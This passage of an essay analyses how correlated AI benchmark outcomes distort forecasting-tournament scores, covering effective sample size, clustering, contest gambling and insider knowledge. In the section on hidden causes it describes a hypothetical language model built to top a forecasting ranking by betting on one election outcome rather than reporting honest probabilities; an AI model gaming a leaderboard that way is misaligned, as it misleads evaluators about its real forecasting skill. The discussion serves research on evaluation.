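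The correlation between record jumps depends on the period over which they are measured. The MMLU record did not move on the day Minerva raised the MATH record, but both records rose sharply over the whole contest round that ended that day. For questions with yearly deadlines, the natural period is a year, and there have been few years to compare. Krakauer's charts show records on five benchmarks all climbing between 2020 and 2025, but any two rising curves look related. A shared surprise would be visible only in how the records departed from their expected paths.

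### When one benchmark moves and another does not

A much better model does not always raise every benchmark record that still has room to rise, as it would if general capability were all that mattered. Minerva's extra training on mathematical text made it far better at MATH but did not make it the best model on MMLU. In December 2024, o3 raised the FrontierMath record more than tenfold, while the RE-Bench record barely changed. In one 2022 forecasting round, results on MATH and MMLU exceeded their forecasts, but results on Adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of image classifiers, fell short. This last case bears most directly on forecast errors because the forecasts missed in opposite directions.

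In the table of six models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.8 points higher on Long HotPotQA. This is weaker evidence of separate abilities, because the four best models on Long HotPotQA all scored between 92 and 94 and may have reached the test's practical ceiling. A benchmark record can also stay unchanged because nobody has run the test on the new model.

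GPT-4 is the main case on the other side, since it was behind new records on both MMLU and MATH within a few months. The correlation between errors probably varies over time. It should be high when a release greatly improves general capability, and low when the gains come from training aimed at one kind of task. A forecaster cannot use a factor calculated from dozens of ordinary models to predict which kind of release will come next.

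### Measuring the correlation between errors

Measuring directly how closely benchmark results move together would require forecasts for the same benchmarks, made equally far in advance, over many separate periods. Researchers would find each outcome's percentile in its forecast distribution, then check whether high percentiles on one benchmark went with high percentiles on another. The sample size is the number of periods, regardless of how many people forecast each one. Several deadlines in one contest add less evidence than their number suggests, because a single jump in performance can make the forecasts for all of them wrong.

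Two substitutes would be quicker. Organisers could ask forecasters what MMLU score they would expect if the MATH score reached 50%, which would show how closely they expect the two scores to be correlated. Researchers could also use a fixed rule, such as extending the recent trend, to predict past benchmark results and check whether its errors are correlated across benchmarks, though people may not make the same errors.

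The factor studies described above analyse scores rather than forecasts, so they do not measure the correlation between forecast errors. AI Digest found a correlation between its respondents' opinions, which could exist even if the outcomes were unrelated. Results exceeded the median forecast on three of four benchmarks in Steinhardt's 2022 round and on four of five in AI Digest's survey for 2025. Correlated errors could produce this pattern, but so could independent errors around forecasts that were too low on average, and two rounds are too few to tell which.

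## How many independent tests of skill does one breakthrough provide?

When one breakthrough settles four questions in a forecasting tournament, the forecasters may have faced only one independent test of skill. The number of independent tests usually lies between one and four, depending on how closely linked the outcomes appeared when the forecasts were made.

### Four forecasts about one event

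Suppose a forecaster thinks a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening, and that four questions will all resolve yes if it happens and no otherwise. They should answer 10% on each question and also put 10% on all four resolving yes. Multiplying the four answers, as if the questions were independent, would give 1 in 10,000.

Multiplying the questions' probabilities can give a badly wrong answer even when the questions depend less strongly on the breakthrough. Suppose the breakthrough still has a 10% chance but only raises each question's chance of a yes to 70%, and that each question has a 3.3% chance without it. Each question's overall chance of a yes is still about 10% (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033). If the questions are otherwise independent, the chance of four yes answers is about 0.1 × 0.7⁴, or 2.4%, which is 240 times the 0.01% that multiplication gives.

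Treating the four AI outcomes in the XPT as independent would make the superforecasters look extremely wrong, because their probabilities (9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%) multiply to about 1 in 32,000. But if they believed that any future with an olympiad gold by 2025 would also bring the three benchmark results, they gave all four a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43. That is the highest possible joint chance, because the chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one.

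The single-question probabilities are compatible with both figures. To find out which is closer, the organisers would have had to ask follow-up questions, such as how likely the MMLU result would be if the MATH result had already happened. If the superforecasters had answered 50% to that, 60% for QuALITY given both, and 15% for the olympiad given all three, their joint forecast would have been 0.093 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.15, or about 1 in 240. These conditional answers are invented, but they are consistent with the published probabilities and give a joint forecast over 100 times as high as the product of those probabilities.

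### How far ahead were the experts?

The likelihood ratios in the domain experts' favour are about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the olympiad. Their combined strength as evidence depends on how many independent tests they represent.

If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65 to 1. If all four reflect one shared event, the ratio for that event is roughly their geometric mean (the fourth root of the product), about 2.8 to 1. An intermediate option is to treat the three language benchmarks as one event and the olympiad, which newer models settled, as another. The geometric mean for the benchmarks is 2.6, and multiplying it by 3.7 for the olympiad gives 9.7 to 1.

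The last column of the table shows how each ratio would change the beliefs of someone who initially favored neither group's forecasts and considered no third possibility.

| Treatment of the four outcomes | Ratio in the experts' favour | Belief that the experts' forecasts were better |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent tests | 65 to 1 | 98% |
| Two tests | 9.7 to 1 | 91% |
| One test | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

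The same four pairs of forecasts can therefore look like near-proof or a modest hint. Even which group comes out ahead is uncertain in principle. If the experts thought the questions were unrelated, they gave the four outcomes together a 0.2% chance. If the superforecasters thought the questions were fully linked, they gave 2.3% and would lead by about 11 to 1. If the assumptions were swapped, the experts would lead by about 2,800 to 1. Nothing suggests that the groups saw the links so differently, but their single-question forecasts don't rule it out.

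These ratios also compare groups, and a group's average forecast can hide links between questions. If half of a group gives 19% to each of four outcomes and the other half gives 1%, the average is 10% on each question, and multiplying the averages gives 1 in 10,000. Multiplying each person's four forecasts first and then averaging the results gives about 1 in 1,500. People who expect fast progress on one benchmark tend to expect it on others, so multiplying group averages probably understates the joint probability implied by the members' own forecasts, even if every member treated the questions as independent.

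The published probabilities for the benchmarks probably cover any score at least as high as the real one, which favours whoever made the higher forecast. Someone certain that every record would reach 100% would get a probability of 1 on all three benchmarks, despite being wrong. A proper likelihood ratio would use the probability each group gave to scores close to the real one, which requires their full distributions. The ratios for the three benchmarks may therefore overstate the experts' lead.

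### Effective sample size

Researchers who study patients at several clinics have a similar problem, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. They use a formula that converts a number of linked observations into an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. For n forecasting questions, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

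Comparing two forecasters means subtracting one's score from the other's on each question. ρ (rho) is the correlation between these differences on any two questions, across the ways events could have turned out. When ρ is 0, the formula gives n, and when ρ is 1, it gives 1.

The divisor comes from the variance of an average. If n score differences are independent and equally variable, their average has 1/n the variance of a single difference. If they are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* calls the design effect. With more variance, luck has more influence on which forecaster comes out ahead.

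The formula uses score differences because two forecasters' scores tend to rise and fall together. *ForecastBench* (2024), which describes a test of how well AI systems forecast, gives the example of one model beating another by the same tiny amount on every question. Both models' scores may vary enormously between easy and hard questions, but the difference stays the same, so the first model clearly did better on that set.

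Suppose a bold forecaster answers 20% on two yes-or-no questions and a cautious one answers 5% on both. On each question, the bold forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.26 if the answer is yes and worse by 0.04 if it is no. Because the difference can take only these two values, ρ, the correlation between the differences on the two questions, equals the correlation between the outcomes. If the bold forecaster had instead given the higher probability on one question and the lower on the other, a breakthrough that settled both as yes would have helped them on one and hurt them on the other, and ρ would have been negative.

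ρ was probably positive for the AI questions in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI experts generally predicted somewhat earlier dates for AI milestones than other participants, so the experts' lead on the four outcomes may reflect one general disagreement about the speed of progress, which the tournament scored four times.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI forecasts, and the correlations between models' benchmark scores are not a substitute. The table therefore covers a range of values.

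| ρ | 4 questions | 20 questions | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, however many questions a tournament has. At ρ = 0.5, raising the number of questions from 4 to 20 adds only 0.3 of an independent test. Four more questions about a separate period with unrelated breakthroughs would add 1.6. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods for this reason. It adds that the forecast dates have to change as well as the resolution dates, because otherwise a single event, such as the 2024 US presidential election, can still affect the results for every period.

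Raising the average ratio of 2.8 to the power of the effective sample size gives a rough estimate of the experts' lead over the superforecasters. The lead is about 14 to 1 at ρ = 0.2, 5 to 1 at ρ = 0.5 and 3 to 1 at ρ = 0.8. An exact calculation would need joint forecasts, which the tournament did not collect.

Even a moderate correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, examined records of 8,808 adults at 73 medical practices. Patients at the same practice had a correlation of 0.288 in whether their kidney function tests were up to date. With about 120 patients per practice, the formula gives an effective sample of about 250. The correlation was much lower for most characteristics, with a median of 0.0185 across 112 of them.

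Littenberg and MacLean could estimate these correlations because they had 73 practices to compare. If one breakthrough settles all the AI questions in a tournament, the analyst has only one group, and its results can't show whether the questions would also have been correlated in other circumstances. They then have to assume a value of ρ or estimate it from other tournaments.

### When the formula misleads

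The formula assumes that every pair of questions is equally correlated. In the XPT, MATH and MMLU were probably more correlated with each other than either was with the olympiad. If the differences are equally variable, the average correlation over all pairs can replace ρ. Suppose the three language benchmarks have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.2 with the olympiad. The average over the six pairs is then 0.4, and the effective sample size is 4 / 2.2, or about 1.8. Giving the olympiad more weight than each of the other questions would raise the effective sample size slightly, because the olympiad overlaps less with the others.

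The effective sample size can also exceed the number of independent tests. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a hidden draw sets the probability of every event to either 1/4 or 3/4, and the events are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two outcomes is 0.25, so the formula's ceiling is 4. But if one forecaster always answers 1/4 and another always answers 3/4, the hidden draw alone decides which of them scores better over many events, so there is really only one test. The formula gives a higher number because it measures how much an average varies, not the number of underlying causes.

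If the answers to many forecasting questions depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow over the next few years, then dozens of questions about separate benchmarks might still mainly test whether a forecaster guessed the pace correctly, even if each question also involves some luck of its own.

Frongillo and colleagues use a definition of correlation in which each event may depend strongly on a limited set of others, while everything outside that set can change its probability only slightly. In US elections, for example, neighbouring districts in New York City affect each other's results far more than they affect results in Los Angeles, though national issues have some influence on all of them. In the XPT, the language benchmarks would be like the neighbouring districts, and the general pace of AI investment would be like a national issue.

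Their results also show how much such links increase the number of events needed to identify a good forecaster. If events come in sets of four that always resolve the same way, a competition needs four times as many events as it would if all were independent. For the looser kind of dependence, their proof requires 16 times as many, because the number grows with the square of the set's size. They leave open whether fewer would be enough.

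### Grouping questions by settling release

One can group the questions that the same release settled and count each group once, which avoids guessing ρ. Frongillo and colleagues similarly propose weighting each set of perfectly correlated events equally, because ordinary scoring gives larger sets more influence.

Grouping related questions barely affects the XPT's overall result. If the four AI outcomes count as one group, the 38 resolved questions become 35 groups, or possibly fewer, since the questions on spending and computing power are also linked to AI progress and the climate questions may be linked to each other. With 35 groups, the margin of error would grow by about 4% (the square root of 38/35 is 1.04). The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts over all 38 questions, and a slightly larger margin of error would not make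 the difference significant.

Grouping the four AI outcomes reduces their combined weight from 10.5% of the total to 2.9%. An expert lead of one standard deviation on all four would then add 0.03 to the experts' overall average instead of 0.11. That would help the superforecasters a little, but both amounts are small.

The claim that superforecasters are worse than experts at forecasting AI depends much more on how the questions are grouped. Grouping turns four observations into one, which doubles the standard error, assuming the usual variation between questions stays the same. But nobody can calculate a standard error from a single group, because there is nothing to compare it with. Treating the olympiad separately gives two groups, which is still far too few for a reliable estimate.

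Statisticians also have a method for groups whose members are only partly alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for AI tests with several questions about the same passage. The calculation takes into account how similar the scores are within each group. If they are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the standard error is the same as it would be without grouping.

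However, the method needs many groups to work well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and that this includes the clustered version. The XPT has only 35 groups, and a table of benchmark results usually has far fewer.

Choosing the groups requires judgement too. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) observe in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation can run along several dimensions, which makes it hard to justify grouping by one and ignoring the others. AI questions could be grouped by release, year, developer or type of task. Grouping by release separates the olympiad from the language benchmarks, while grouping by subject puts it with MATH. Abadie and colleagues argue that the choice should be based on how researchers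 drew the sample or assigned treatments in an experiment. Forecasting tournaments rarely draw their questions at random from a defined population, so this rule doesn't give a clear answer.

Another weakness of grouping questions by the release that settled them is that nobody knows the groups until the results are in. If no breakthrough comes, every question about a high score may resolve no, with no single release to connect them. Those results are just as closely linked, because the lack of a breakthrough explains them all. An analyst who groups the yes results but counts each no result separately would give too much credit to forecasters who expect little progress. Organisers could avoid this by defining groups in advance, for example by grouping all questions about language benchmarks that share a deadline.

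A wide range of subjects helps make questions independent but doesn't guarantee it. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that its significance tests treat questions as independent and could overstate confidence if accuracy is correlated within a topic. Its researchers are somewhat reassured by the variety of their sources, but a table in Paleka and colleagues' paper shows that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in the collection came from a single database of armed conflicts.

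### Leaving one release out

A simpler check is to recompute a result without one release and see whether the conclusion changes. An analyst can drop every question the release settled, or keep the questions and use the record as it would have stood without the release. The second method is more informative but requires guessing what other laboratories would have achieved.

In the XPT, the experts lead by 2.6 to 1 without the olympiad question, if the three language benchmarks are counted as one event. On the olympiad question alone, they lead by 3.7 to 1. The experts are ahead either way, so no single release accounts for the direction of the result. But both leads could come from the same general expectation of faster progress.

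Replacing a record with the earlier score works better for the 2022 round of Steinhardt's contest, because the earlier scores are known. The crowd's forecasts were too low by an average of 11.6 points across the four benchmarks. Without Chinchilla, the MMLU record would have been Gopher's 60.0%, and the average error would have been 9.8 points. Minerva accounted for nearly all of the average error. Without it, the published MATH record would have stayed at 6.9%, and the average error would have been 0.8 points.

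The same check helps with claims about which forecasters are better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the contest as evidence that the Hypermind forecasters, whom it calls superforecasters, underestimated progress by the widest margins. It adds that superforecasters again underestimated benchmark progress in the second year. But GPT-4 produced both the MATH and MMLU results that year, so they form a single group.

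The table adds up the errors in the July 2022 median forecasts for the two benchmarks. In the last column, the records are Minerva's 50.3% on MATH and Flan-PaLM's 75.2% on MMLU instead of GPT-4's scores.

| Forecaster | Total error with GPT-4 | Total error without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 19.4 points | 16.5 points |
| Steinhardt | 7.8 points | 29.5 points |
| Metaculus | 7.8 points | 31.5 points |

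Without GPT-4, Hypermind goes from last place to first. The last column is an extreme case, but Hypermind would still have come first if other laboratories had reached 60% on MATH and 78% on MMLU. Its total error would have been 9.6 points, compared with 17 for Steinhardt and 19 for Metaculus.

Leaving out a release shows only how much a ranking depends on it, and here the whole order of the three forecasts depended on GPT-4. The reversal does not prove that Hypermind's forecasters were better, because GPT-4 did come out and anticipating such models was part of the task. Removing every large surprise from the record would reward people who never expect one.

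## Can one correct bet on a breakthrough make a forecaster look skilled?

It can, if the forecaster gave the breakthrough a higher chance than rivals did and the tournament asked many questions that depended on it. The resulting lead may reflect foresight, but a lucky guess, a deliberate gamble or inside knowledge would produce the same scores.

### When a shared surprise cancels out

Suppose a tournament has thirty questions, and twenty of them resolve yes if a certain breakthrough comes and no if it doesn't. If it comes, two forecasters who both gave it a 10% chance will each score 0.81 on all twenty. Both will have very bad averages, but those twenty questions hurt them equally, so the other ten decide who ranks higher.

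Suppose an optimist gave the breakthrough a 30% chance and a pessimist gave it 5%. If it happens, the optimist scores 0.49 on each of the twenty questions and the pessimist scores 0.9025, a gap of about 0.41. To catch up, the pessimist would have to beat the optimist by an average of more than 0.8 on the remaining ten questions, where the largest possible gap is 1. The tournament has counted a single disagreement, with a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1, twenty times.

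In July 2022, the median forecasts from Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters were within a point of each other on both MATH and MMLU, so GPT-4's release gave almost no evidence about which of them was better. Hypermind's MMLU median was about ten points lower than theirs, and the same release opened a wide gap in accuracy between Hypermind and the other two.

Forecasters can also agree that a much stronger model is coming but disagree about its effects. If one forecaster expects gains mainly in mathematics and another expects them mainly in reading, the model's results on mathematics and reading benchmarks give some evidence about who understood the technology better.

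### A gambler who wins half the time

A forecaster can look skilled by betting on a breakthrough without believing it is likely. Suppose twenty questions all depend on one event that has a 50% chance of happening. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better) whatever happens. A gambler answers 95% to each and scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. The gambler averages 0.4525, much worse than the honest forecaster, but has a 50% chance of finishing with a nearly perfect record on all twenty questions.

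Spreading the questions over more events makes this harder. The gambler has to be right on more than 72.5% of the questions to beat 0.25. With five independent events and four questions on each, the gambler must call at least four events correctly, which has a probability of 6 in 32. With ten events, the gambler must call at least eight correctly, which has a probability of 56 in 1,024.

| Independent events | Chance that answering 95% beats 50% | Chance that answering 70% beats 50% |
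|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 5% | 17% |
| 20 | 2% | 13% |

The last column, which counts ties as losses, is for a more cautious gambler who answers 70%. This answer worsens the average score by only 0.04, and the gambler still wins over ten events about one time in six. Moderate exaggeration is therefore harder to detect than extreme exaggeration.

The more entrants a contest has, the more likely it is that one of them will win by luck. If ten gamblers choose sides at random on five events, the chance that at least one beats the honest forecaster is 87%. Over ten events, it is still 43%.

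MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, asks how long luck can hide a difference in skill. A forecaster who is always 10 points off will sometimes outscore one who knows the true probabilities, all near 50%. If the questions are independent, this happens about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% over 400. But if the 400 questions concern only four breakthroughs, and the worse forecaster errs in the same direction on every question about each one, it happens 31% of the time.

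### Betting on a hidden cause

In the gambler example, the event settles every question outright. Paleka and colleagues show that the same thing happens when a hidden cause only changes the odds. In their example, a language model is tested as a forecaster by answering questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. An honest model would estimate each answer under a Republican and a Democratic presidency and average the two. A model built to top the ranking would assume that one party would win. It would fail badly about half the time, but it would have a much better chance of coming first.

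Paleka and colleagues' toy model resembles the hidden draw in Frongillo and colleagues' example, but adds an honest forecaster. One flip of a hidden fair coin sets the chance of heads on every visible flip to 2/3 or 1/3. One gambler always answers 2/3, another always answers 1/3, and the honest forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, always answers 1/2. The model uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. These are the expected scores per flip.

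| Forecaster's answer | Flips favour heads | Flips favour tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The gamblers average −0.75 across the two columns, so the honest forecaster does best on average. But in each column, one of the gamblers beats the honest forecaster. More flips make this worse, because the results show more clearly which gambler guessed the hidden coin. The honest forecaster comes first only if heads make up between about 41.5% and 58.5% of the flips, which has a 14% chance of happening with ten flips and roughly a 4% chance with a hundred.

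Adding benchmarks that all depend on the same new model would be like adding flips. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models bet this way, so their model shows what a ranking rewards but is not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

### Prizes for coming first

People have deliberately made such bets to win forecasting contests. In January 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers for probabilities on 71 questions about the coming year, and 508 entered. Alexander's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) quotes the winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". Kupyn thought the other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also push inflation and asset prices away from what most people expected. He therefore gave higher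 probabilities on those questions than he would have given to each on its own. He reasoned that finishing last was no worse than finishing second, and thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, had announced in his pseudonym that he was being overconfident on purpose. He explained that Alexander had promised the winner eternal glory, and that he would have answered honestly if Alexander had asked for honesty.

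Kupyn's win still took some skill, since he was right that others underestimated the chance of an invasion. We can't tell how much from his score because he deliberately enlarged the bet, and he also credited luck.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) used simulations to measure this incentive in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. A forecaster who knew the true probability distribution for each question competed against 30 less accurate forecasters in a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three. The forecaster won a prize 13.46% of the time by answering honestly, 16.2% by distorting one answer, and 17.3% by distorting two. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments and has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The figures for distorted answers are also the best results from many distortions tried. The gain over honesty seems real, but the difference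 between distorting one answer and two could be noise.

In simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions, the forecasters who reached the top five most often were skilled ones who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than the unskilled group.

In these simulations, Sempere and Lawsen found that forecasters gained much less from distorting a single answer once a tournament had about ten questions. The simulated questions were independent, so ten questions about one breakthrough would offer less protection against distortion, because a forecaster could place the same bet on all of them.

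One remedy is to award the prize by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that forecasters gain by improving their expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) presents one method that makes honest reporting the best strategy and gives the most accurate forecaster the highest chance of winning. A second method almost certainly picks the best forecaster when there are enough events, but it assumes that learning one event's result wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others. That assumption fails when one breakthrough settles several questions.

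At least one of the AI contests, Steinhardt's, had weaker incentives of this kind because it divided its prize pools among dozens of people. Reputation can matter more than money, though. Sempere and Lawsen point out that Good Judgment recruits its superforecasters from the top 2% on its public site, which makes a high rank valuable even without a prize. Good Judgment also requires more than 100 forecasts, which limits how much one lucky bet can help.

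### Is foreseeing a breakthrough the skill that counts?

This may seem to miss the point of forecasting AI, since governments and laboratories want warning of large changes. Someone who had given Minerva's result a 30% chance in 2021 would have been more useful to them than someone who was two points closer on a slow-moving benchmark. It is also reasonable for a breakthrough to count heavily in the scores, because a release that settles twenty questions probably matters more than one that settles a single question. An average that weights all questions equally can hide a good forecast on the question that mattered most.

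This is a good argument for giving a breakthrough a large weight when judging how useful a forecast was. But the larger weight doesn't make the forecast better evidence of skill, because an event that matters twenty times as much is still one event. Someone who was right about it may be the right person to consult about the next breakthrough, but the score alone is only modest evidence of that.

Some evidence suggests that a spectacular success can be a sign of poor forecasting skill. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that the people most likely to predict an extreme event are those who habitually make extreme predictions, such as someone who raves about every new product. They tested this in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating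 the odds were just lucky*, the survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and the economists with big wins against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run.

Alexander's next contest had a similar case. Bitcoin began 2023 at about $16,500 and ended it at $43,000. *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that better forecasters were more likely than worse ones to expect a rise, but less likely to expect one that large.

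These results don't fully answer the objection. Denrell and Fang define ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts, but someone who cares mainly about breakthroughs might accept a poor average in exchange for early warning of them. Interest rates can also return to normal, whereas AI records never fall. An economist who always predicts a crisis is usually wrong, but someone who always predicted fast progress on MATH after 2021 would have been right several times.

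Sceptics can also look skilled through luck, and more often than enthusiasts do. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year. A sceptic who always says 1% scores better than a forecaster who says 10% in nine years out of ten, although the sceptic's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.098 against 0.090. A long run of years without a breakthrough therefore makes people who dismiss breakthroughs look skilled.

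### Separating foresight from luck

Correctly predicting several breakthroughs is better evidence of skill than predicting one, but only if the record also includes quiet periods. In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters, five foresee four out of five breakthroughs and raise a false alarm in one quiet year out of ten. Ten others predict a breakthrough every year, and the rest never do. In a year with a breakthrough, about 14 people call it correctly, and only four of them have any foresight. A second breakthrough would make skill slightly harder to identify, since the ten who always predict one would be right again while one of the four might miss it. A single quiet year would show that those ten lack foresight, because all of them would wrongly predict a breakthrough.

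Records over more than one contest are rare, but *Who Predicted 2023?* includes a small one. Of the 15 highest scorers in 2022, five entered again and finished, on average, at the 88th percentile, or about 395th. Alexander concludes that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest to luck. Five people who chose to return are a small sample, but their results suggest that the first contest measured some real skill. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute came seventh in 2022 and beat all but four of 4,215 participants in 2023. He could see other people's forecasts before making his own in the second contest, but two such results are much harder to attribute to one lucky bet.

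Written reasons can help distinguish two forecasters with the same score, as they did when Steinhardt checked his predictions about MATH and MMLU. A gambler who expects a leap without knowing why can't describe in advance what will cause it. However, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared several predictors of forecasters' accuracy over a season and found that past accuracy was the strongest. A score for the quality of their explanations beat older text-based measures.

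Contests also discourage people from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use what they reveal. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. For a $50,000 tournament on AI progress, Metaculus resorted to requiring at least three comments from each participant.

The width and shape of a forecast can also help distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a benchmark record will be near 20% if no new model is released and near 60% if one is. A forecaster who thinks a release has a 30% chance should put about 70% of their probability around the lower score and 30% around the higher one. A gambler who puts nearly all of it around the higher score will do better if the model is released, but the first forecast is still more credible because its author can state how likely the release seemed and what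 would happen without it. Over many releases, one can check whether a forecaster's intervals contain the outcome about as often as they should, whereas one narrow interval that happened to contain the outcome is weak evidence of skill.

Forecasters can also show skill after a surprise by quickly working out what it implies for other questions. This is a different ability from foreseeing the surprise, and there are more chances to observe it because every new result calls for a revision. After Minerva, Hypermind's forecasters raised their MMLU median by less than Steinhardt thought existing methods already justified. Revisions can also be too large, as those to FrontierMath forecasts apparently were after the o3 announcement. Denrell and Fang's research connects extreme calls with overreaction, according to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, so one should judge revisions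 by whether they were the right size as well as by their speed.

### Knowing the result early

Some forecasters may succeed because they already know the answer. Laboratories test models for months before releasing them, and employees and outside testers see the scores. One participant in Hypermind and XPT skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's result. If they had instead entered a narrow forecast around 86%, when Hypermind's median was 72.5%, they would have seemed to have extraordinary foresight.

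Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether withholding the forecast was right. One argued that prediction markets should welcome inside knowledge because it makes their forecasts more accurate. Another replied that OpenAI's employees and testers have a duty of confidentiality and may not trade on what they learn. The first argument has some merit if the goal is only to get the best estimate of next year's MMLU score, but a forecast based on inside knowledge is useless for measuring skill because it reflects the forecaster's access to information.

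Private knowledge is also harder to rule out than luck. A person with continuing access to one laboratory could be right about release after release, and would have no need to exaggerate. Signs of private knowledge include very narrow intervals far from everyone else's and success limited to one company's models. A missing explanation can also be a sign. Sempere and Lawsen note that when a forecaster with a good record enters 100% and leaves the comment blank, others may infer private information and copy the forecast, which gives them the insider's advantage too.

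Organisers could let participants withdraw from a question without penalty by giving them the crowd's median, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest for any skipped question. They would have to keep the withdrawal confidential until the question resolved, because an insider who publicly declined to forecast a benchmark would reveal that an unpublished result existed.

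## Do repeated underestimates show a bias in forecasts of AI progress?

Even a perfectly calibrated median forecast is too low half the time, so one release that beats a forecast is weak evidence of bias. Several separate underestimates could be stronger evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says researchers have persistently underestimated how soon breakthroughs will come, and cites forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for 2022 and 2023. Three releases produced those four scores, so it is better to count releases than scores.

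### Nine underestimates

Each settling release appears once in the table, next to the median forecast of people who had not yet seen it.

| Release | Question | Forecast made | Median | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | MMLU, June 2022 | September 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Minerva | MATH, June 2022 | September 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| GPT-4 | MMLU, June 2023 | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too low |
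| o3 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | December 2024 | About 11% | 24% when announced | Too low |
| Google's and OpenAI's olympiad models | Year of first IMO gold | October 2022 | After 2025 | 2025 | Too late |
| Gemini 3 Pro | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly too low |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cybench, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
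| GPT-6 Astra | First 50% on ARC-AGI-3 | June 2026 | About the end of 2026 | September 2026 | Slightly too late |

o3 did not set the final FrontierMath record, but its score alone exceeded the median. The GPT-4 row uses Hypermind's forecast.

If a median forecast is unbiased, the outcome is as likely to be above it as below it. The sign test uses this assumption to calculate the probability of the observed error directions, regardless of the size of the errors. For the first five releases, the probability that all five medians underestimate progress is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. For all nine, it is 1 in 512. If five overestimates would have been equally surprising, the first figure doubles to 1 in 16.

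### Selection, trends and learning

People write about these releases because they upset forecasts, so a list of them leaves out many forecasts that were about right or too high. Such a list could show only underestimates even if forecasts were unbiased, just as listing only the heads from 20 fair coin tosses gives an unbroken run of heads. Shortfalls are also easy to overlook because there is often no announcement when every laboratory misses the score that forecasters expected.

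Four more benchmark results from the 2022 and 2025 rounds illustrate this. The medians were too high for Adversarial CIFAR-10 and SWE-bench Verified, and too low for Something Something v2 and OSWorld. With these included, 11 of 13 medians were too low. The chance of at least 11 is about 1 in 89, which is still unlikely but far less so than 1 in 512. Some of the models behind the added results may already be in the table, in which case they would be counted twice.

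The test also assumes that the surprises are independent, although laboratories share methods and keep buying more computing power. Suppose progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and a median forecast turns out too low 80% of the time if progress is fast and 20% of the time if it is slow. Each median then has a 50% chance of being too low, so it is unbiased overall, but the chance of five underestimates in a row is 0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 6.

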